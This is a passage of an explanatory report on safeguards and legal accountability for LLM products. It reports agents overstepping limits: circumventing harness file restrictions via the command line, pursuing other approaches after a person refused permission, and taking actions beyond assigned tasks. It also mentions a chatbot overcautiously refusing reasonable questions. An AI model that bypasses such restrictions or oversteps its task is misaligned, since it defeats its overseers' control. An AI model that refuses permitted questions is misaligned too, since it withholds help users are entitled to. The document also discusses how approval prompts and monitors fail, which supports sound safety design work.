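A rule also has to cover an effect no matter how the agent tries to produce it. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could get around those restrictions through the command line. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the boundary.

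### Checking the outcome against the goal

Rules can't ensure that a system meets a goal nobody wrote down. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that cancels doctor's appointments when a user asks it to "plan my day efficiently". The agent may have permission to edit the calendar, in which case a permission check would allow the cancellations, so the software has to compare the resulting day with what the user wanted. In the pharmacy chatbot, an outcome check would look for the alcohol warning in the message the customer will see, after the formatting step has shortened it.

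Such a check needs the original goal. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the comparison to the user's own restriction with a general warning about sensitive actions, their monitor found 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. False alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 cases.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a formatting script also deleted documentation. In its usual setup, the agent avoided the damage in one of the 11 tasks. When it ran on YoloFS, a filesystem that lists the changes after every command and lets the agent undo them, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, the agent took it for normal deployment when a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The projects had at most 41 lines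 of code, so the agent would probably miss more in a large one.

### A second check on the crisis reports

In the earlier calculation, 100 of 10,000 messages came from people in crisis. The crisis service flagged 95 of these and 495 ordinary messages. Suppose the employer adds a second check with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the server files a report only if both flag a message. If their errors are independent, the second check also flags 10% of the 495 ordinary messages (49.5) and 90% of the 95 crisis messages (85.5). The product therefore misses 14.5 crisis messages instead of 5.

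| When the server files a report | False reports | Missed crises | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crisis service flags the message | 495 | 5 | 84% |
| Both flag it, with independent errors | 49.5 | 14.5 | 37% |
| Both flag it, and the second check repeats the service's errors | 495 | 10 | 85% |
| Either flags it, with independent errors | 1,435.5 | 0.5 | 94% |

The third row is possible even though the second check meets its specification. With 90% specificity, the check can wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 ordinary messages, including all 495 that the crisis service wrongly flagged. It can also miss ten crises, including the five the service missed. The employer would then have paid for a check that prevented no false reports and raised the number of missed crises from five to ten.

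The two checks are likely to make the same mistakes if both read the same text, along with the same weeks of messages about deadlines. A check that uses different information, such as the employee's answer to a question, is more likely to make different mistakes.

Even when the two checks make independent errors, stakeholders' interests still conflict. In the second row, about 446 employees avoid a false report, but nine or ten more people in crisis get no response, or one for every 47 false reports avoided. An employee who was only tired might welcome the change, but the family of someone in crisis might not. The employer wants staff to trust the service and to reach those in danger. Filing a report when either check flags a message misses almost no crises but nearly triples the false reports.

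The employer can reduce the conflict by separating the offer of help from the formal record. A flag from the crisis service alone could lead to a private offer to talk to a counsellor, while a formal report would need both flags. If the errors are independent, 95 of the 100 people in crisis would then get an offer, and false reports would still fall to 49.5. Another 495 messages would lead to offers that their senders didn't need, but this would bother most people much less than a formal report. This design is supported by arithmetic and an engineering argument, so the employer would still have to test whether people in crisis accept the offer.

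### Asking a person before an irreversible act

Some decisions depend on knowledge that only a person has. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software always blocks the most dangerous actions and allows low-risk ones, so people decide only about the rest.

People often approve these requests without much thought. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about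 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In August 2026, Anthropic made this classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, in place of approval for each action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

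Anthropic sells the product and published its own figures, so independent replication would help. The testers also worked in an environment created for the study and had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But the groups weren't randomly assigned, and users who choose manual approval may do different work.

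Better prompts may help people notice unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, and gave each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
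| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain. Doing so lowered the adjusted rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may do worse than these volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe.

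Letting users set permission rules in advance can reduce prompts but weaken protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven, while those who first set standing rules blocked about 40%. The rule-setting group set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it was asked about. These approvals account for 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

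Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For 31 people, their rules led to a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight. All of them approved the call, although it wasn't part of the task. Yan also recruited additional participants only for the group with standing rules, so the full comparison was not fully randomized.

Asking users fewer, larger questions may work better than asking them to approve each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but they seem to read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that an approval prompt should also show whether the action is recoverable.

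### Passing on uncertainty and allowing reversal

A later component can't act on information that an earlier one left out. If the crisis service sent each flag with the remark that triggered it and an estimate of the chance that the flag is wrong, the server could respond differently to a probable crisis than to a faint suspicion. The extra information helps only if the server's rule uses it. The case for this change rests on engineering arguments.

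The gate built by Hossain and colleagues applies a version of this idea by returning "unknown" when evidence is missing, instead of treating the action as safe or as a violation. They suggest sending such cases to a person with the missing evidence stated, so that people focus on cases the software can't decide. Components should also pass on the user's goal in the user's own words, as Hossain and colleagues do in their approval prompt, because each paraphrase can lose part of it.

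Being able to undo an agent's changes can limit harms that get past all the other measures. YoloFS holds the changes separately until the user accepts them, so the user could still have rejected the damage in the three tasks where the agent overlooked it. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and needed the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it. Undoing changes can therefore replace some of the prompts that tire people out.

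But reversal has to be available before the harm occurs. Among the misuse reports where the outcome was known, 40% described harm that nobody could fully undo. Reversal can't make anyone forget a secret, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads sensitive files. Similarly, the employer can delete a false crisis report but can't make a manager forget it. The employer could keep each report unread for a day so that the employee can object, provided a counsellor has already contacted her in case the crisis is real. The product team could also use the objections to count false reports, which it couldn't do with the original design.

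### How safeguards create new interactions

A safeguard is another component, so it can combine badly with the rest of the product. For example, if people become less careful with each approval prompt they see (approval fatigue), adding a prompt for a harmless action makes the prompt for a dangerous action less effective, even though both appear when they should. Users may also switch prompts off. Automatic approval was among the causes in 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

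Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful review, though. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 18 actions automatically, leaving participants with ten prompts. They blocked about 54% of the overreaching actions, no more than participants who were prompted for all 18.

Filters can remove correct warnings. Hong and colleagues give output validation that suppresses correct answers as an example of an unsafe control action. Suppose the employer adds a filter that deletes sentences about suicide, to stop the chatbot from giving dangerous advice. The filter could also delete the sentence that gives a suicide helpline number. The team could add the number after the filter has run, or check that it appears in the final message. This is again an engineering argument, but anyone with a test account can check it in a few minutes.

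Having two checks can also lead each party to rely on the other. Suppose the crisis service's provider learns about the second check and lets its own specificity fall from 95% to 90% to catch more crises. False reports would double from 49.5 to 99, even though the second check works as well as before. The second check's staff might also approve flags quickly because they assume the service has already done the difficult part. Such reliance could also explain why Yan's participants approved more after setting rules, but the study didn't test this. The employer can guard against such reliance by setting required error rates for each check and measuring them separately.

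### Whether more layers help

If everything else stays the same, adding a check that can block actions never lets more dangerous actions through, but it may not stop many more. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943 (89.0% to 89.6%), while adding the classifier to human review would have raised it from 143 to 943. The value of a layer depends on which errors the existing layers already catch, so the number of layers is a poor measure of safety.

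Safeguards can do more than add complexity and new ways to fail. Natanzi and Tang argue that defences against individual attacks rarely combine well, but the gate in the invoice experiment stopped 46 of 52 unauthorised effects and added a median of 24 milliseconds to each check when records were complete. Safeguards that remove a capability can even make a product simpler.

When a team tests the product with and without a new safeguard, it should also measure how well the existing safeguards, including human reviewers, work alongside the new one. If the reviewers refuse fewer dangerous actions, the team can remove the review prompts that catch the fewest of them and repeat the comparison.

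## Deciding who is responsible

Somebody has to make each of these repairs, but after an interaction harm every party may be able to show that it did its job. In the workplace chatbot case, the employer, the crisis service provider and the model's developer could all show this. The employee still has a formal record of a crisis she never had, and she wants to know who is responsible for it.

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) treat accountability as an arrangement in which a party explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can impose consequences. The arrangement fails if the wrong party has to explain. They argue that when a product is assembled from several companies' services, typically no one controls the whole chain, and the parties involved may differ from one use to the next.

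### What each party can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps their suppliers and customers, but often nobody further away. The employer knows the provider of the crisis service. If that service runs on another company's model, the employer may never learn which one. The developer of the chatbot's open-weight model may not know that the employer exists, since anyone can download the model. The same difficulty arises with the layered system prompts that concerned Neumann and colleagues.

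The horizon makes risks hard to assess. The provider knows how a crisis detector was built and the employer knows what happens after it flags a message, but judging whether the detector is safe requires knowing both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows or controls enough of both to assess the risks reliably. This seems too pessimistic for the chatbot, since the employer could have foreseen the false reports with a simple calculation. Their conclusion applies better to a provider that changes its service without telling customers.

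A map of the industry could help people see a little further along the supply chain. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors from more than 13,000 public documents. They argue that such a map can help regulators see where to intervene. But public documents leave out private deals, and a link between two companies doesn't show which of their components handled a particular employee's message.

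People can also feel responsible only for the part they build. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily accepted that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with it. One, who worked on general methods, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had turned the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who assembled machine translation demonstrations from existing components, thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service, and expected the next engineer to know about bias. A technical lead at a company with defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers.

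Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity lets engineers build systems too large for any one of them to understand. It also gives them a respectable reason not to ask what happens outside their own part, which is where interaction harms arise. The evidence comes from interviews in which 27 people described their work, so it can't establish how often this attitude leads to harm. Widder and Nafus would rather strengthen relationships between neighbours in the chain than expect every engineer to foresee every outcome. In the chatbot's case, the crisis service's engineers might ask the employer what it does with a flag.

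### Hiring software that passes in parts

In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) studied how lawmakers have dealt with this problem in hiring. They reviewed research from three databases and analysed the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144. They argue that a program that reads CVs, a program that ranks applicants and a cut-off set by the employer can each appear unbiased but discriminate when combined. They didn't measure bias in any hiring system, so they give no figure for how much the connections between components change it.

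A hiring product can fail a test for discrimination that each of its components would pass. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, adverse impact is presumed if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose the CV reader passes on 80% of applicants from one group and 68% from another, and the ranking program then shortlists 50% of those from the first group and 42.5% from the second. At each step the second group's rate is 85% of the first's, so both programs would pass. Overall, however, 40% of the first group and 28.9% of the second reach the shortlist, so the product fails with a ratio of about 72% (0.85 × 0.85).

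Any of the three companies could have prevented this. If either vendor had raised its ratio from 85% to 95%, their combined ratio would have passed at about 81%, but neither had a reason to, because each had met the standard. The employer couldn't rewrite the programs, but it could have counted how many applicants from each group reached the shortlist and stopped using the combination. It could have done this without seeing inside either program, provided it had data on the applicants' groups. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that job platforms can hold such data without having to share it.

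Sharma and Molamohammadi add that the company legally required to correct discrimination and the company technically able to do so are often different, and they don't have to cooperate. New York's law places all its duties on employers, who must obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. Vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may not have been covered by the law, but the figure gives little reason to think that a duty on the employer alone will produce audits of the whole system. They recommend such audits, along with contracts that settle in advance who pays when components interact badly.

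### What the injured person needs

An injured person may care about more than blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to a harm. The table applies them to the false crisis report.

| Response | What it would mean for the employee | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse: halting the harm | Managers stop acting on the report | Employer |
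| Repair: restoring her earlier position | The report disappears, and everyone who read it learns that it was wrong | Employer, and the service provider for any copy it kept |
| Reparation: compensating her | She receives money for the damage | Any party that accepts liability or loses in court |
| Prevention: avoiding the next case | Nobody files a report without a counsellor's agreement | Employer, with better error figures from the provider |

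Hopkins and colleagues argue that a response must be achievable, and that the necessary parties must either agree to it or have to accept it. In their hypothetical example, a company updates a program that transcribes doctors' speech in a hospital. The new version is better overall but worse at some medical terms in certain accents. As a result, another company's program, which uses the transcripts to estimate the risk of sepsis, becomes less accurate, and several hospitals cancel their contracts for the sepsis program. The sepsis company may not know that the transcription company exists.

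Who can repair the harm depends on how the market is organised. If one firm supplied everything, it could find and fix the problem, but it would have little incentive to admit fault. If the firms were independent, a hospital could easily switch to another sepsis program, but switching might not help if the new program used the same transcripts. The case is invented, so it illustrates how redress can fail but is not evidence of how often that happens.

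The employer can provide recourse for the false crisis report and do most of the repair by itself, even if nobody ever agrees on the cause. It can therefore delete the report before arguing with its suppliers.

### What each legal route requires

In law, *fault* usually means a failure to take reasonable care, which is different from a component's departure from its specification. A company can meet its own specification exactly and still be negligent if a careful company would have written a different one. The details vary by country, but in outline the employee would have three routes to compensation:

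| Route | What she has to show | If every component met its specification |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A party owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused her foreseeable harm | The claim can still succeed, because combining the components this way may have been careless |
| Contract | A party made her a promise and broke it | The claim usually fails, unless someone promised her something about the whole product |
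| Defective product | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and caused damage of a kind the law covers | The claim can succeed against the maker of the whole product, but probably not against a component's maker |

Foreseeability is often the hardest part of a negligence claim about AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Nobody could have predicted which employees the crisis service would wrongly flag, but the employer could have predicted that most of the reports would be wrong, so a claim against it looks reasonable. A claim against the provider looks weaker, unless the provider knew that customers turned its flags straight into formal records.

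In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held a deployer liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, although another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

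The decision supports the view that a customer can hold the deployer to what its chatbot says. But the chatbot's answer was wrong, so the case is not a clear example of interaction harm. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. It also did not have to divide responsibility between the airline and a supplier.

Contracts matter more between companies than between a company and an injured person. The employee has no contract with the crisis service, and the employer can't sue the provider for breach if the service did what the provider promised. A provider that promises less is in breach less often, so the earlier dispute over what counts as a fault has a practical consequence. Smaller customers can rarely demand more. Cobbe and colleagues describe the usual terms of AI services as take-it-or-leave-it.

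### The EU's new rules on defective products

The third route is about to change in the European Union. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. It covers software, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, states that the directive will apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A 1985 directive will continue to govern older products.

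Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it, including products connected to it. This test suits harms caused by interactions between components, because an unsafe product can be defective even if every component met its own specification.

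Article 8 covers both the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component. A connected digital service counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the product's manufacturer controls or authorises the connection. An employer that built a chatbot and connected a crisis service to it could not avoid liability by blaming the service, but the service's provider could rely on Article 11, which exempts a component's manufacturer if the defect comes from the design of the product containing the component. A company does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so model developers won't be liable for everything that third parties build on their models.

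If several parties are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the injured person claim the full amount from any of them, so she doesn't have to work out each party's share. National law governs how the parties then divide the cost. When every component is sound, though, the maker of the combination may be the only liable party and have to bear the whole cost.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

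The directive's main limitation for LLM products is that it covers only certain kinds of damage. These include death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to psychological health, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner did not use professionally. Invasion of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves. The employee with the false report would probably have no claim unless it had made her ill, and the rejected job applicants would have none. An employee in crisis who came to physical harm because the chatbot failed to alert anyone might have a strong claim. Someone could also claim if an agent had irretrievably deleted their private emails, unless the agent was free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

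Data protection law, which the directive does not affect, is a more promising route for the false report. The employer is probably a *controller*, the party mainly responsible for how it uses personal data. AI providers tend to describe themselves as *processors*, which only follow a controller's instructions and have fewer duties. Cobbe and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice gives more weight to the facts than to such contractual labels, and has held that a chain can have several controllers. But joint controllers have to agree on who does what, which is difficult if they don't know about each other.

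### Article 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. The *provider* is the party that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer* is the party that uses it. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can therefore be a provider. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the Act because it could have made a business that put an AI service to a new use responsible for how another company had trained it, while leaving that company with no duties.

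Article 25 of the final Act partly addresses this criticism. A business becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate by supplying information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on what information and access they will give, though most free, open-source components are exempt. The duty to cooperate could have given the employer facts it had no way to see for itself, but an original provider can avoid that duty by adding a sentence to its terms.

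Article 25 does not yet bind anyone because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since August 2025, a narrower duty has required developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for the businesses that build on them. Many free, open-source models are exempt, perhaps including the one in the crisis chatbot. The chatbot itself may not be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that monitor and evaluate workers, so the chatbot's status could depend on what the employer does with the reports.

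### Deployer, developer or both

The argument for holding the deployer, here the employer, responsible is that it chose how to combine the components. It connected the database to the crisis service, wrote the rule that turned a flag into a formal case, and decided not to ask the employee first. No other party could have tested the whole product, and the employer could have prevented most of the false reports without changing anyone else's component. It is also the only party the employee knows, so she can complain to it without first investigating its suppliers.

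But the deployer would then also be responsible for things it can't see or control. If the provider of the crisis service lets its specificity drop without telling anyone, the employer pays for the additional false reports. Suppliers that never pay have little reason to disclose their changes, so the employer would be no better informed the next time. A large employer might be able to insist on notice in its contract, but a small one probably couldn't.

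Others would hold the upstream companies responsible because they know the technology. A developer can correct a weakness once for all its customers, and it usually has more money and expertise than they do. In the chatbot's case, this argument applies much better to the crisis service's provider than to the model's developer. The provider knew the service's error rates and could have warned customers never to treat a flag as a diagnosis. The developer of the open-weight model knew nothing about the employer, and the model had already received a crisis plan stating that there was a crisis.

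Even the provider of the crisis service didn't know how the employer would use its flags, and the service's error rates were acceptable for some uses but not for others. A company that had to pay for every bad combination would probably forbid many uses or make its product too cautious, which has drawbacks too. Hopkins and colleagues describe a shop whose chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products because of the upstream model's safety rules.

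Reed and colleagues favour sharing responsibility. The organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the false report, the employer would bear most of the responsibility. The provider's share would depend on what it disclosed, and the model developer would have little or none. Microsoft, a major supplier of AI services, funded the research, so readers may want to examine how much responsibility the proposal leaves with organisations that use AI.

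However, sharing responsibility can leave the injured person worse off. *No One to Blame* (2026), which classifies obstacles to accountability for AI, describes how responsibility shared within an organisation can become so diluted that nobody is answerable. Several companies can produce the same result by blaming one another until the employee gives up. The companies would also have to agree on their shares, and even the causal shares depend on how an investigator counts the contributing steps. On Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper mentions that such problems have already led people to argue for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, or for enterprise liability.

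Separating the employee's claim from the division of costs among the companies resolves much of the disagreement. The employer can be held responsible to her for the whole harm, because it chose the combination of components and can delete the report. It can then recover part of the cost from a supplier that hid a known weakness or changed its service without notice. This works only if suppliers have to disclose such changes, so the law has to help customers too small to put that duty in a contract. If the provider had advertised its flags as confirmed crises, it should bear much more of the cost, perhaps most of it.
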